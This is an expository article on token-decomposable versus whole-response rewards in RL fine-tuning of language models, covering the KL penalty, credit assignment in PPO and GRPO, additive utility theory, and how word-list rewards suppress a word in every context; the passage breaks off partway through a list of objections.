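# Token-Decomposable Rewards and Whole-Response Judgments in Language Model Fine-Tuning

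## How a language model is trained on a score

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained to predict text from a large body of writing. One widespread kind uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring rule gives the response a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The scoring rule can give a whole-response reward, which is one number for the finished response, or a token-decomposable reward, which is the sum of scores for individual words, sentences or reasoning steps. Standard training has usually mixed the two. Because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, the training algorithm must somehow apply even a whole-response reward to the individual words.

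### Tokens and the policy

Tokens are the small pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) sometimes use "token" and "word" interchangeably, but they warn that the meanings differ slightly. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For example, the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had 50,257.

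At each point the model takes the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, together the prefix, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats, until it draws a marker that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation is a policy, and a language model in training is a policy in exactly this sense. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

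$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

It follows that no algorithm can make a response more likely without making at least some of its tokens more likely after their prefixes.

### Raising the probability of good responses

Training aims at the highest average reward over a set of prompts and over the responses that the policy writes to them. The usual algorithms share one shape of update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as

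$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior. The gradient is the direction in which to change them to make token $y_t$ more likely after its prefix, and $\Psi_t$ is a number that measures how good the result was. A positive $\Psi_t$ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm samples responses from the policy and shifts probability toward what scored well. It therefore doesn't need a better response for the model to copy, but it can only reinforce what the policy already writes occasionally. Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute $\Psi_t$.

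### Fitting a reward model to human choices

For some tasks, such as math problems, a program can check whether the result is correct and score it 1 or 0. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one, because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Even so, people often disagreed about which was best. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

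The common practice today is to compare two responses at a time and to fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ has a score $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

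Suppose the reward model scores one response at 2.0 and another at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first response 82% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked the first response, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the labeler picked the second, the loss is 1.70 and the training step pushes the scores toward the opposite order more than four times as strongly. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same predictions because, as Lambert points out, only differences matter and a single score has no meaning by itself.

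### Why the score arrives at the last token

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. It processes text from left to right and has processed the whole response only at the last token, so the software takes the score there. The extra layer can also produce numbers at earlier positions, but the comparison loss never fitted those numbers to any target. In the models that *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) covers, the earlier numbers were almost always negative, and only the number at the end marker counted as valid.

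A response that hits the length limit before its end marker has no trustworthy score. The training setup in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) assigns such responses a large negative reward, for example −10. The last token is the first point at which a score exists, but this does not imply that the score is due to that token.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labelers compared. Left to maximize the score alone, a policy can drift to text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

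$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the penalty keeps the policy's choices varied and holds it near the text on which the reward model is valid. In the paper's style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

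Because the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over tokens, so is the penalty. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write out the reward that each token receives. Divide the policy's probability for token $y_t$ by the starting model's probability for it, and call the logarithm of this ratio $\ell_t$. The token's reward is then

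$$r_t = -\beta\, \ell_t \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{if } t < T.\end{cases}$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 where the starting model gave it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.05$, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, that token lowers the reward by 0.035. A token that has become less likely raises it slightly. The standard reward is thus already a whole-response score plus a sum of token terms, each of which depends on the prefix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still describes this as the usual arrangement.

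Longer responses tend to receive a larger total penalty, because the penalty at each position is never negative when averaged over the tokens that the policy might write next. With an average divergence of 0.01 per token and $\beta = 0.05$, a response of 100 tokens loses 0.05, while one of 20,000 tokens loses 10, which is ten times the reward for a correct answer under a 1-or-0 reward. According to *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), this could stop a model from learning to reason at length, and the paper's training method adds a separate bonus to compensate. Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

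### One action or many

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents two ways to describe this training as a reinforcement learning problem. In the first, the prompt is the situation, the complete response is a single action, and one reward follows. In the second, every prefix is a situation, every next token is an action, and each token can receive its own reward.

The many-action description needs two more quantities, the return and the advantage. The return from token $t$ is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Unlike other fields, language model training normally does not discount later rewards, since the score concerns the response as a whole. The advantage of a token is the expected return after writing it minus the expected return from the prefix before the next token is chosen. The latter is the value of the prefix, $V$. Using the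 advantage as $\Psi_t$ in place of the raw return reduces noise. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so subtracting the same value for each of them cancels out on average. With the raw return, if all of a policy's responses scored between 5 and 6, training would push up the probability of every response it sampled.

Treating each token as an action, rather than the whole response as one action, does not change what earns reward. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so with exact expectations both descriptions lead to the same average update. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that estimates made partway through a response do not help in practice, given that the only real score comes at the end. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summarization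 and assistant dialogue, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference responses. Their cleanest test compared REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992 that they applied to the response as one action, with a version that treats each token as an action. On summaries, the one-action version beat the reference responses in 70.7% of comparisons, versus 70.4% for the per-token version. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% versus 36.4% with one base model and 55.3% versus 52.3% with another.

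PPO, the standard many-action algorithm of the time, did worse, at 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%. That gap is harder to interpret, because in the last case PPO's responses had shrunk to about 16 tokens on average, against 47 for one-action REINFORCE. This looks more like a failed training run than evidence against the many-action view. All of these responses were also short, so the results provide little evidence about texts of many thousands of tokens.

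### How PPO and GRPO spread the same score

For example, a model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and responds with five tokens: "It", "is", "Canberra", a full stop and the end marker. The answer is correct and receives a final score of 1. This example omits the KL penalty.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), named for its limit on how far one update can move the policy, trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the value of each prefix. At each token the algorithm computes the surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + V(\text{next prefix}) - V(\text{current prefix})$, where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $V$ is zero after the end of the response. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the city appears, and that token has no reward of its own, the surprise is 0.4. PPO then works backwards through the response to compute each token's advantage using generalized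 advantage estimation, $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of four responses name Canberra and two name Sydney. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so every token in a correct response has an advantage of +1 and every token in an incorrect one has an advantage of −1.

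| | It | is | Canberra | full stop | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic's value before the token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Surprise | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| PPO advantage ($\lambda = 0.95$) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GRPO advantage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PPO gives little credit to what comes after "Canberra", the decisive word, but it gives the words before it almost as much credit as "Canberra" itself, because a $\lambda$ near 1 passes later surprises back nearly in full. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would remove the credit passed back to earlier words and leave only the surprises, 0.40 on "Canberra" and 0.10 on the end marker, but the credit would then depend entirely on the critic's estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO reached steadily lower rewards as they reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.

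GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but in this example the training still favors the correct answer. All four responses begin with "It is", so those two tokens receive +1 twice and −1 twice after identical prefixes, and the updates cancel. The remaining updates make "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely, with a harmless effect on the punctuation. Comparing responses serves the same purpose as the critic in PPO. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal. GRPO also moves any KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the training objective.

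GRPO is popular largely because it avoids the memory and computation that a critic requires. A critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles both, according to Shen and colleagues. Its estimates also become unstable when the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end of the response.

### The credit assignment problem

The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens or steps were responsible for a final score. It hardly matters for a response of five tokens. But two responses of 20,000 tokens usually diverge near the beginning, and after that they share no prefixes on which upward and downward pushes on token probabilities could cancel. Training then raises or lowers the probabilities of sound and unsound steps in the same response together, and only averaging over a great many samples can separate them.

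*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a solution to a grade-school math problem takes around 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and were scored only once, at the end. Zhang calls one shared advantage for all tokens a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter runs. In a long agent run that fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the shared advantage penalizes dozens of correct later actions as heavily as the mistake. Zhang counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that try to divide the final signal more finely.

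## When a reward is a sum over tokens, and when that matters

A list of good and bad words, the KL penalty and a method that divides a final score among tokens all produce rewards that are sums over tokens. They differ widely in what they can reward because their terms may depend on different amounts of the text. A word list that scores "very good" above "very bad" must also score "not good" above "not bad". A sum whose terms may depend on all the text so far can match any judgment of the finished response exactly.

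### What each term may depend on

Take a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the last of which is the end marker. A token-decomposable reward has one of three forms:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(y_t), \qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(x, y_{<t}, y_t), \qquad R=\sum_{k} g_k(x, y).$$

In a word-list reward, $w$ assigns one fixed number to each vocabulary entry, such as +1 for "thanks" and −1 for a swear word. A prefix-dependent score $s$ can assign the same token different numbers after different prefixes, as the per-token terms of the KL penalty do. A full-context score $g_k$ rates the $k$-th segment of the response (a token, phrase or sentence) based on the whole text, including what comes later. A person who reads an answer to the end and then marks the false sentences produces full-context scores.

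A word list is the special case of a prefix-dependent score where the prefix has no effect. Similarly, a prefix-dependent score is the special case of a full-context score where later text has no effect.

### Any whole-response score is a sum of changes

Let $R(x,y)$ be any whole-response score, for example one reader's overall impression. Choose a function $F$ that gives every prefix a number, subject to two conditions: $F$ is 0 for the bare prompt, and it equals $R$ for a finished response. Its values in between can be anything. Now score each token by the change it makes in $F$, writing $y_{\le t}$ for the response up to and including token $t$:

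$$s_t = F(x, y_{\le t}) - F(x, y_{<t}).$$

Adding these scores gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \big[F(x,y_{\le 1}) - F(x)\big] + \big[F(x,y_{\le 2}) - F(x,y_{\le 1})\big] + \dots + \big[F(x,y) - F(x,y_{<T})\big] = F(x,y) - F(x) = R(x,y).$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last values remain. The proof assumes nothing about $R$, so prefix-dependent scores can reproduce any whole-response reward, and writing a reward as a sum does not by itself restrict it. With the end marker, $F$ can have one value for "The film was good" as an unfinished text and another for it as a complete response.

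If $F$ stays at 0 until the end marker, the last token receives the whole score, which is the standard arrangement. If $F$ is the average final score that the policy would reach from each prefix, the terms are the surprises that PPO computes. In the example about Australia's capital, these were 0.40 on "Canberra" and 0.10 on the end marker. They add up to 0.50 rather than the final score of 1 because the critic's value for the bare prompt was 0.50. This offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response scores higher.

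Even with the identity, good token scores are hard to find. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{94}$ prefixes of 20 tokens, too many to tabulate $F$, so a neural network has to estimate it from a tiny sample. Errors at intermediate prefixes cancel in the total, but they move reward from one token to another.

### Why a word list fails on "not bad"

Suppose that a reward should favor positive film reviews, and that labelers compare two-word verdicts. They prefer "very good" to "very bad", and "not bad" to "not good". A word list that agrees with them must satisfy

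$$w(\text{very}) + w(\text{good}) > w(\text{very}) + w(\text{bad}), \qquad w(\text{not}) + w(\text{bad}) > w(\text{not}) + w(\text{good}).$$

Canceling "very" from the first inequality shows that "good" must outscore "bad". Canceling "not" from the second shows that "bad" must outscore "good", so no numbers satisfy both. Using separate lists of scores for the first and second positions leads to the same contradiction, because "good" and "bad" are always in second position. Multiplying positive word scores does not help either. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the mathematics of decisions with several criteria, point out that taking exponentials turns any sum into a product with the same ranking.

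Suppose we fit such data with a reward model that gives each word a fixed score. Let $d$ be the score of "good" minus the score of "bad". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the verdict containing "good" is $\sigma(d)$, whatever word precedes it. If half the comparisons involve "very" and half involve "not", the best fit is $d = 0$, and the model predicts a 50% chance for each verdict in every comparison. If 90% involve "very", the best fit is $d = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. The model then agrees with the labelers in 90% of all comparisons, but it also predicts with 90% confidence that people prefer "not good" to "not bad". A policy trained on these word scores would learn to favor "good" even after "not".

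One repair is to score pairs of neighboring words, so that "not bad" gets its own score. The reward is then a sum over overlapping groups, a form that *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) studies for preferences in general. With three positions, a function $h_1$ scores the first two words together, a function $h_2$ scores the last two, and the reward is $h_1(y_1,y_2) + h_2(y_2,y_3)$. This handles the two-word verdicts but fails on "really very good", "really very bad", "not very good" and "not very bad". When we compare the "good" and "bad" versions, the shared pairs "really very" and "not very" cancel just as the single words did, so "very good" would have to score both above and below "very bad". Longer windows can handle these phrases, but they fail in the same way when "not" is further from "good" or "bad".

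### A test for interaction between two positions

The same reasoning gives a general test. Hold the rest of the response fixed and vary two positions, with $a$ or $a'$ in one and $b$ or $b'$ in the other. Then compute

$$I = \big[R(a,b) - R(a,b')\big] - \big[R(a',b) - R(a',b')\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain from writing $b$ in place of $b'$ next to $a$, and the second is the same gain next to $a'$. If the reward is a sum of a score for each position, the gains are equal and $I = 0$. The converse also holds. If $I = 0$ for all choices of tokens, fix a reference pair $a_0, b_0$, and it follows that

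$$R(a,b) = R(a,b_0) + R(a_0,b) - R(a_0,b_0),$$

which is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. For responses of a fixed length, the reward is a sum over all positions exactly when every pair of positions passes the test whatever the other tokens are. Replacing one token is then worth the same in every context, so the total follows from a reference response by changing its tokens one at a time and adding fixed gains. A word list must meet a further condition, because each word has the same score at every position. It gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total.

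If "very good" is worth 2, "very bad" −2, "not good" −1 and "not bad" 1, then $I = 4 - (-2) = 6$. The test also detects interactions that don't reverse any preference. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe a person who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy only at 2, wealthy only at 1, and neither at 0. This person always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty, yet $I = 3 - 1 = 2$. A gamble in which all four combinations are equally likely has an average value of 2, while an even chance of both or neither has an average value of 2.5. Health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both gambles, so any sum of separate values would rate the gambles equally.

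A policy samples responses at random, as a gamble samples outcomes, and training maximizes its average reward, so this milder kind of interaction matters too. Adding separate scores of 2 for health and 1 for wealth would rank the four combinations correctly but still give the wrong values for the gambles.

The test comes from the theory of additive utility, which economists and psychologists developed to find out when a person's preferences among bundles of goods can be represented by adding up a value for each good. Gerard Debreu gave an early general treatment in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted in 1983). The central condition, preferential independence, is that a person's preferences about some of the goods do not depend on the amounts of the others. Debreu proved that if this condition holds for every group of goods, at least three goods matter, and preferences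 vary continuously, then an additive value exists. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky reached similar results by algebra in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), and Wakker argued in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) that the algebraic approach is better. A 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa made preferential independence a practical tool for decision analysis. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate how the condition can fail with diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The example of "very" and "not" has the same structure.

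Words do not vary continuously, and for a finite set of options independence is necessary but no longer enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine combinations that passes every independence check, although no separate values add up to it. The contradiction appears only when four comparisons are combined. A complete ranking of finitely many options fits a sum exactly when it contains no list of comparisons in which the preferred options have, position by position, the same entries as the rejected ones. For example, suppose the preferred options are "very good" and "not bad" and the rejected ones are "very bad" and "not good". Both pairs have "very" and "not" in first position and "good" and "bad" in second, so any sum gives them the same total, and the preferred options cannot both score higher. Such a list rules out a sum even if all but one of its comparisons are ties. Linear programming,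 a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can decide whether any word scores fit a given set of comparisons.

### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

A well-known result in reinforcement learning seems to show that the limits of word lists apply to all sums of rewards. The result concerns Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

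Their main example has two states and two actions, A and B, and the task is to use each action exactly once. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards in the two states, with any discount already included. Then

$$\big[r_1(A) + r_2(B)\big] + \big[r_1(B) + r_2(A)\big] = \big[r_1(A) + r_2(A)\big] + \big[r_1(B) + r_2(B)\big].$$

The two desired sequences together earn as much as the two undesired ones, so the desired sequences cannot both earn more than the undesired ones. This is the same proof as the "very/not" one, with states in place of word positions. A more natural example is an agent on a grid that should keep moving in whichever direction it starts. If the state contains only the agent's coordinates, the reward cannot depend on the direction of earlier moves.

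Abel and colleagues tested many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly every one. For each environment, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, treated each set as a task, and used linear programming to search for a reward. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

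For a language model, however, the state is the full prefix. The second state after A therefore differs from the second state after B, so a reward function can assign reward to B in one and to A in the other. In fact, every ranking of responses has a Markov reward on prefixes. If we number all possible responses in order of preference and treat the numbers as whole-response scores, the telescoping identity lets us split each score into per-token changes. The theorem still holds, but its examples depend on states that leave out part of the history. Abel and colleagues attribute the limit to this exclusion. They set history-dependent rewards aside partly because such rewards become harder to learn as the history grows, a difficulty that also applies to language models.

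Rewards cannot express every preference about policies. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only after prefixes neither ever writes. No fixed reward on responses, whether a whole-response judgment or a sum over tokens, can make a mix of responses the unique optimum. Suppose users ask for a coin toss and the developer wants "heads" half the time. If the policy writes "heads" with probability $p$, its average reward is $p\,R(\text{heads}) + (1-p)\,R(\text{tails})$. If the two rewards differ, the best $p$ is 0 or 1, and if they are equal, every $p$ is equally good. The KL penalty can hold $p$ near its starting value only because it depends on the policy's own probabilities.

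### Words whose meaning depends on later text

Prefix-dependent scores can always produce the right total, but they cannot always assign the penalty to the word a reader would identify as the problem. Suppose a reward for nature writing subtracts 1 for every word that refers to a financial institution, and the policy writes either "The bank was muddy" or "The bank was hiring". The total should be 0 for the first sentence and −1 for the second. A word list would have to penalize "bank" in both sentences, or penalize "hiring" and therefore also penalize "The farm was hiring".

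The first three words are the same in both sentences, so any prefix-dependent scores for them are also the same, and the whole difference of 1 must come from the later words. Suppose "bank" turns out to mean a financial institution in 80% of the texts the policy generates that begin "The bank". If $F$ is the average final score, the word "bank" receives −0.8, and the last word's score must make up the difference.

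| | The | bank | was | last word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-dependent, "muddy" | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Prefix-dependent, "hiring" | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Full-context, "muddy" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-context, "hiring" | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The 0.8 on "muddy" makes up for an earlier penalty that turned out to be unwarranted. Someone who read each score as a judgment of a single word would wrongly conclude that "muddy" was excellent and the riverbank was a mistake.

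Whether this harms training depends on which rewards the algorithm credits to each token. If it uses the return, "bank" in the "muddy" sentence gets −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. If it uses only the token's own score, "bank" gets −0.8, because the later +0.8 is not credited to it. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the token's own score when there are no reference texts. A policy trained this way that had learned to write "muddy" every time would still get −0.8 for "bank", because the scorer had learned the old odds, and the policy would drift toward other words for no good reason. Yang and colleagues refit their scorer periodically during the first half of training, since the texts it scores change along with the policy.

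A full-context score puts the penalty on "bank" itself, which describes the fault better but creates a worse incentive in return-based training. The return of "hiring" counts only rewards from that word onward, so it is 0, the same as for "muddy". Training would discourage "bank" and give no signal about the later choice between "hiring" and "muddy", which decided what "bank" meant. Algorithms normally leave earlier rewards out of a token's return on the assumption that the token cannot change them, but with full-context scores it can. Crediting every token with the total for the whole response avoids the problem but makes the signal noisier.

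Later tokens often clarify earlier ones because tokens can be smaller than words. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, note that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 contains pieces such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. They therefore score segments of up to about twenty tokens. A new segment begins wherever the starting model is very uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. A segment's score depends on the segment and the prefix, so it can reflect how "cod" continues within the same segment. It can reflect how "muddy" clarifies "bank" only if both words are in the same segment, but "muddy" is likely to start a new one because the next word could as easily have been "hiring".

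### Total, timing, source and cut

Arguments about "dense" or "token-level" rewards often mix up four separate questions.

Two rewards that give every response the same total have the same best policy, however they distribute that total across tokens. A reward based on a word list is therefore just as limited when the software gives the total at the end of the response, and splitting a whole-response judgment across tokens loses nothing. The total can also change unnoticed between two stages of a method. Yin and colleagues fit their segment scores so that the average over a response predicts which response people prefer, then rescale the scores and train the policy on their sum.

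Suppose the software gives a fixed total reward in parts, each depending only on the prefix so far, instead of all at the end. The return from token $t$ then shrinks by the reward given before $t$. That amount depends only on the prefix, so subtracting it, like subtracting the critic's value, leaves the average update unchanged. Without discounting, giving reward earlier can therefore reduce noise and speed up learning, but it does not change the best policy. The same fact underlies the theorem on potential-based shaping.

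The parts can come from a person, from a program or from a model that infers them from judgments of whole responses. In the last case, those judgments may not determine the parts. With a word list they nearly do, because replacing one word with another changes the total by exactly the difference between their scores. When terms share context, different sets of scores can give the same totals. Braziunas and Boutilier take the three-position sum above and suppose that $h_1$ rates two combinations at 10 and 5. Adding to $h_1$ an amount that depends only on the shared middle position, −5 in the first case and +5 in the second, and subtracting the same amount from $h_2$ reverses the ratings in $h_1$ to 5 and 10 but leaves every total unchanged. Token scores inferred from totals alone therefore have no meaning of their own unless the method adds a rule for choosing among the possible splits.

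Experiments rarely vary the total reward and its timing separately. In a 2025 addition to their paper, Yang and colleagues report training 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models with either a token-level reward model or a standard whole-response one. With GPT-4o as judge, the token-level version scored 49.3 against 36.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult user requests, and 45.8 against 40.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a similar test. The two reward models can differ both in which response they score higher and in when they give the reward, so the gain may come from better totals, earlier rewards or both.

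Finally, a reward can be a sum over criteria instead of positions. A rubric might give 3 points for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for tone. Bouyssou and Pirlot work through a similar example, in which a consultant compares offices by commuting time, access for clients, services, size and cost. Each criterion applies to the whole office, just as each rubric item applies to the whole response. The problems with "not bad" and the riverbank therefore don't arise with a rubric.

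A rubric that adds up separate points handles interactions between criteria poorly. For example, readers may prefer a right answer to be confident and a wrong one to be hesitant. Separate points for accuracy and confidence cannot express this, since confidence would have to earn points when the answer is right and lose them when it is wrong. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many specialists hold that such failures almost always come from badly chosen criteria. In this case, replacing "confident" with "as confident as the evidence allows" fixes the problem. Whoever writes a rubric can redefine its items in this way, whereas the entries of a word list are fixed by the language.

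## Why a word-list reward changes a word in all its senses

A word list cannot rank both "very good" and "not bad" correctly, and the same limitation affects how often a trained policy uses each listed word. Suppose a developer wants to discourage threats and subtracts a point for every "kill". The policy that scores highest under this reward writes "kill" less often both in threats and in instructions for closing a frozen program. This behavior is context-blind, meaning that the policy avoids or overuses a word regardless of whether it fits the context.

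### The best policy under a word list

For a single prompt $x$, training on a word list with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} w(y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The best policy has a simple formula. Take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of the response's total word score over $\beta$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one:

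$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t} w(y_t)\Big).$$

To see why nothing does better, solve this formula for the total word score, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and substitute it into $J$. The terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

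The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for rewards in general. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula was already standard in statistical physics and control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

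A word-list reward is a sum of per-word scores, so its exponential is a product with one factor per word. Each "kill" multiplies the probability of a response by the same factor, regardless of the surrounding words.

The policy writes one token at a time, so we also need the best probabilities for the next token. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all the ways a response could continue gives, for two candidate words $a$ and $b$ after the same prefix,

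$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{w(a)-w(b)}{\beta} + \log\frac{C(a)}{C(b)}.$$

Here $C(a)$ is the average of $\exp(\text{total word score}/\beta)$ over the continuations that the starting model would write after $a$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the equivalent rule for any reward. If $b$ is a substitute with a score of zero, and both words lead to equally good continuations, the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ shift by $w(a)/\beta$ after every prefix.

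### "Kill" in a manual and in a threat

Let "kill" have a score of −1 and every other word a score of 0, and set $\beta = 0.5$. The log-odds of "kill" then fall by 2, which multiplies its odds by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. Suppose the starting model gives "kill" a probability of 0.60 after "If the program hangs, open a terminal and", where the likely continuation is "kill the process". After "Tell anyone and I will", it gives "kill" a probability of 0.20.

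| | Technical answer | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of "kill" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Starting odds | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Odds under the best policy | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The policy receives the whole prefix as input, so it could learn to drop "kill" from threats and keep it in technical answers, but that would lower $J$. Counting both reward and penalty, a policy that left the probability of "kill" at 0.60 in the technical answer would score 0.23 below the best policy on that prompt. Leaving it at 0.20 in the threat would lower the score by only 0.11. Changing the harmless use therefore raises $J$ more, because "kill" is more probable there.

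The continuation term can make the shifts unequal, but it depends on how many listed words are likely to follow, not on what the word means. Technical answers that use "kill" once tend to use it again. If a second "kill" follows in half of the continuations after the first "kill", but in only a tenth of those after "stop", the odds of "kill" in the technical answer are multiplied by 0.084 instead of 0.135, and its probability drops to 0.11. The harmless use is then reduced more than the threat. A longer list that also penalized "blood" and "knife", which often follow a threat to kill, could instead reduce the threat more.

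### Three objections

The first objection is that the starting model already distinguishes between the word's senses, and the best policy keeps that distinction. The odds of "kill" are six times as high in the technical answer as in the threat, both before and after training. With a mild score, the policy therefore still writes "kill" mostly where it fits.

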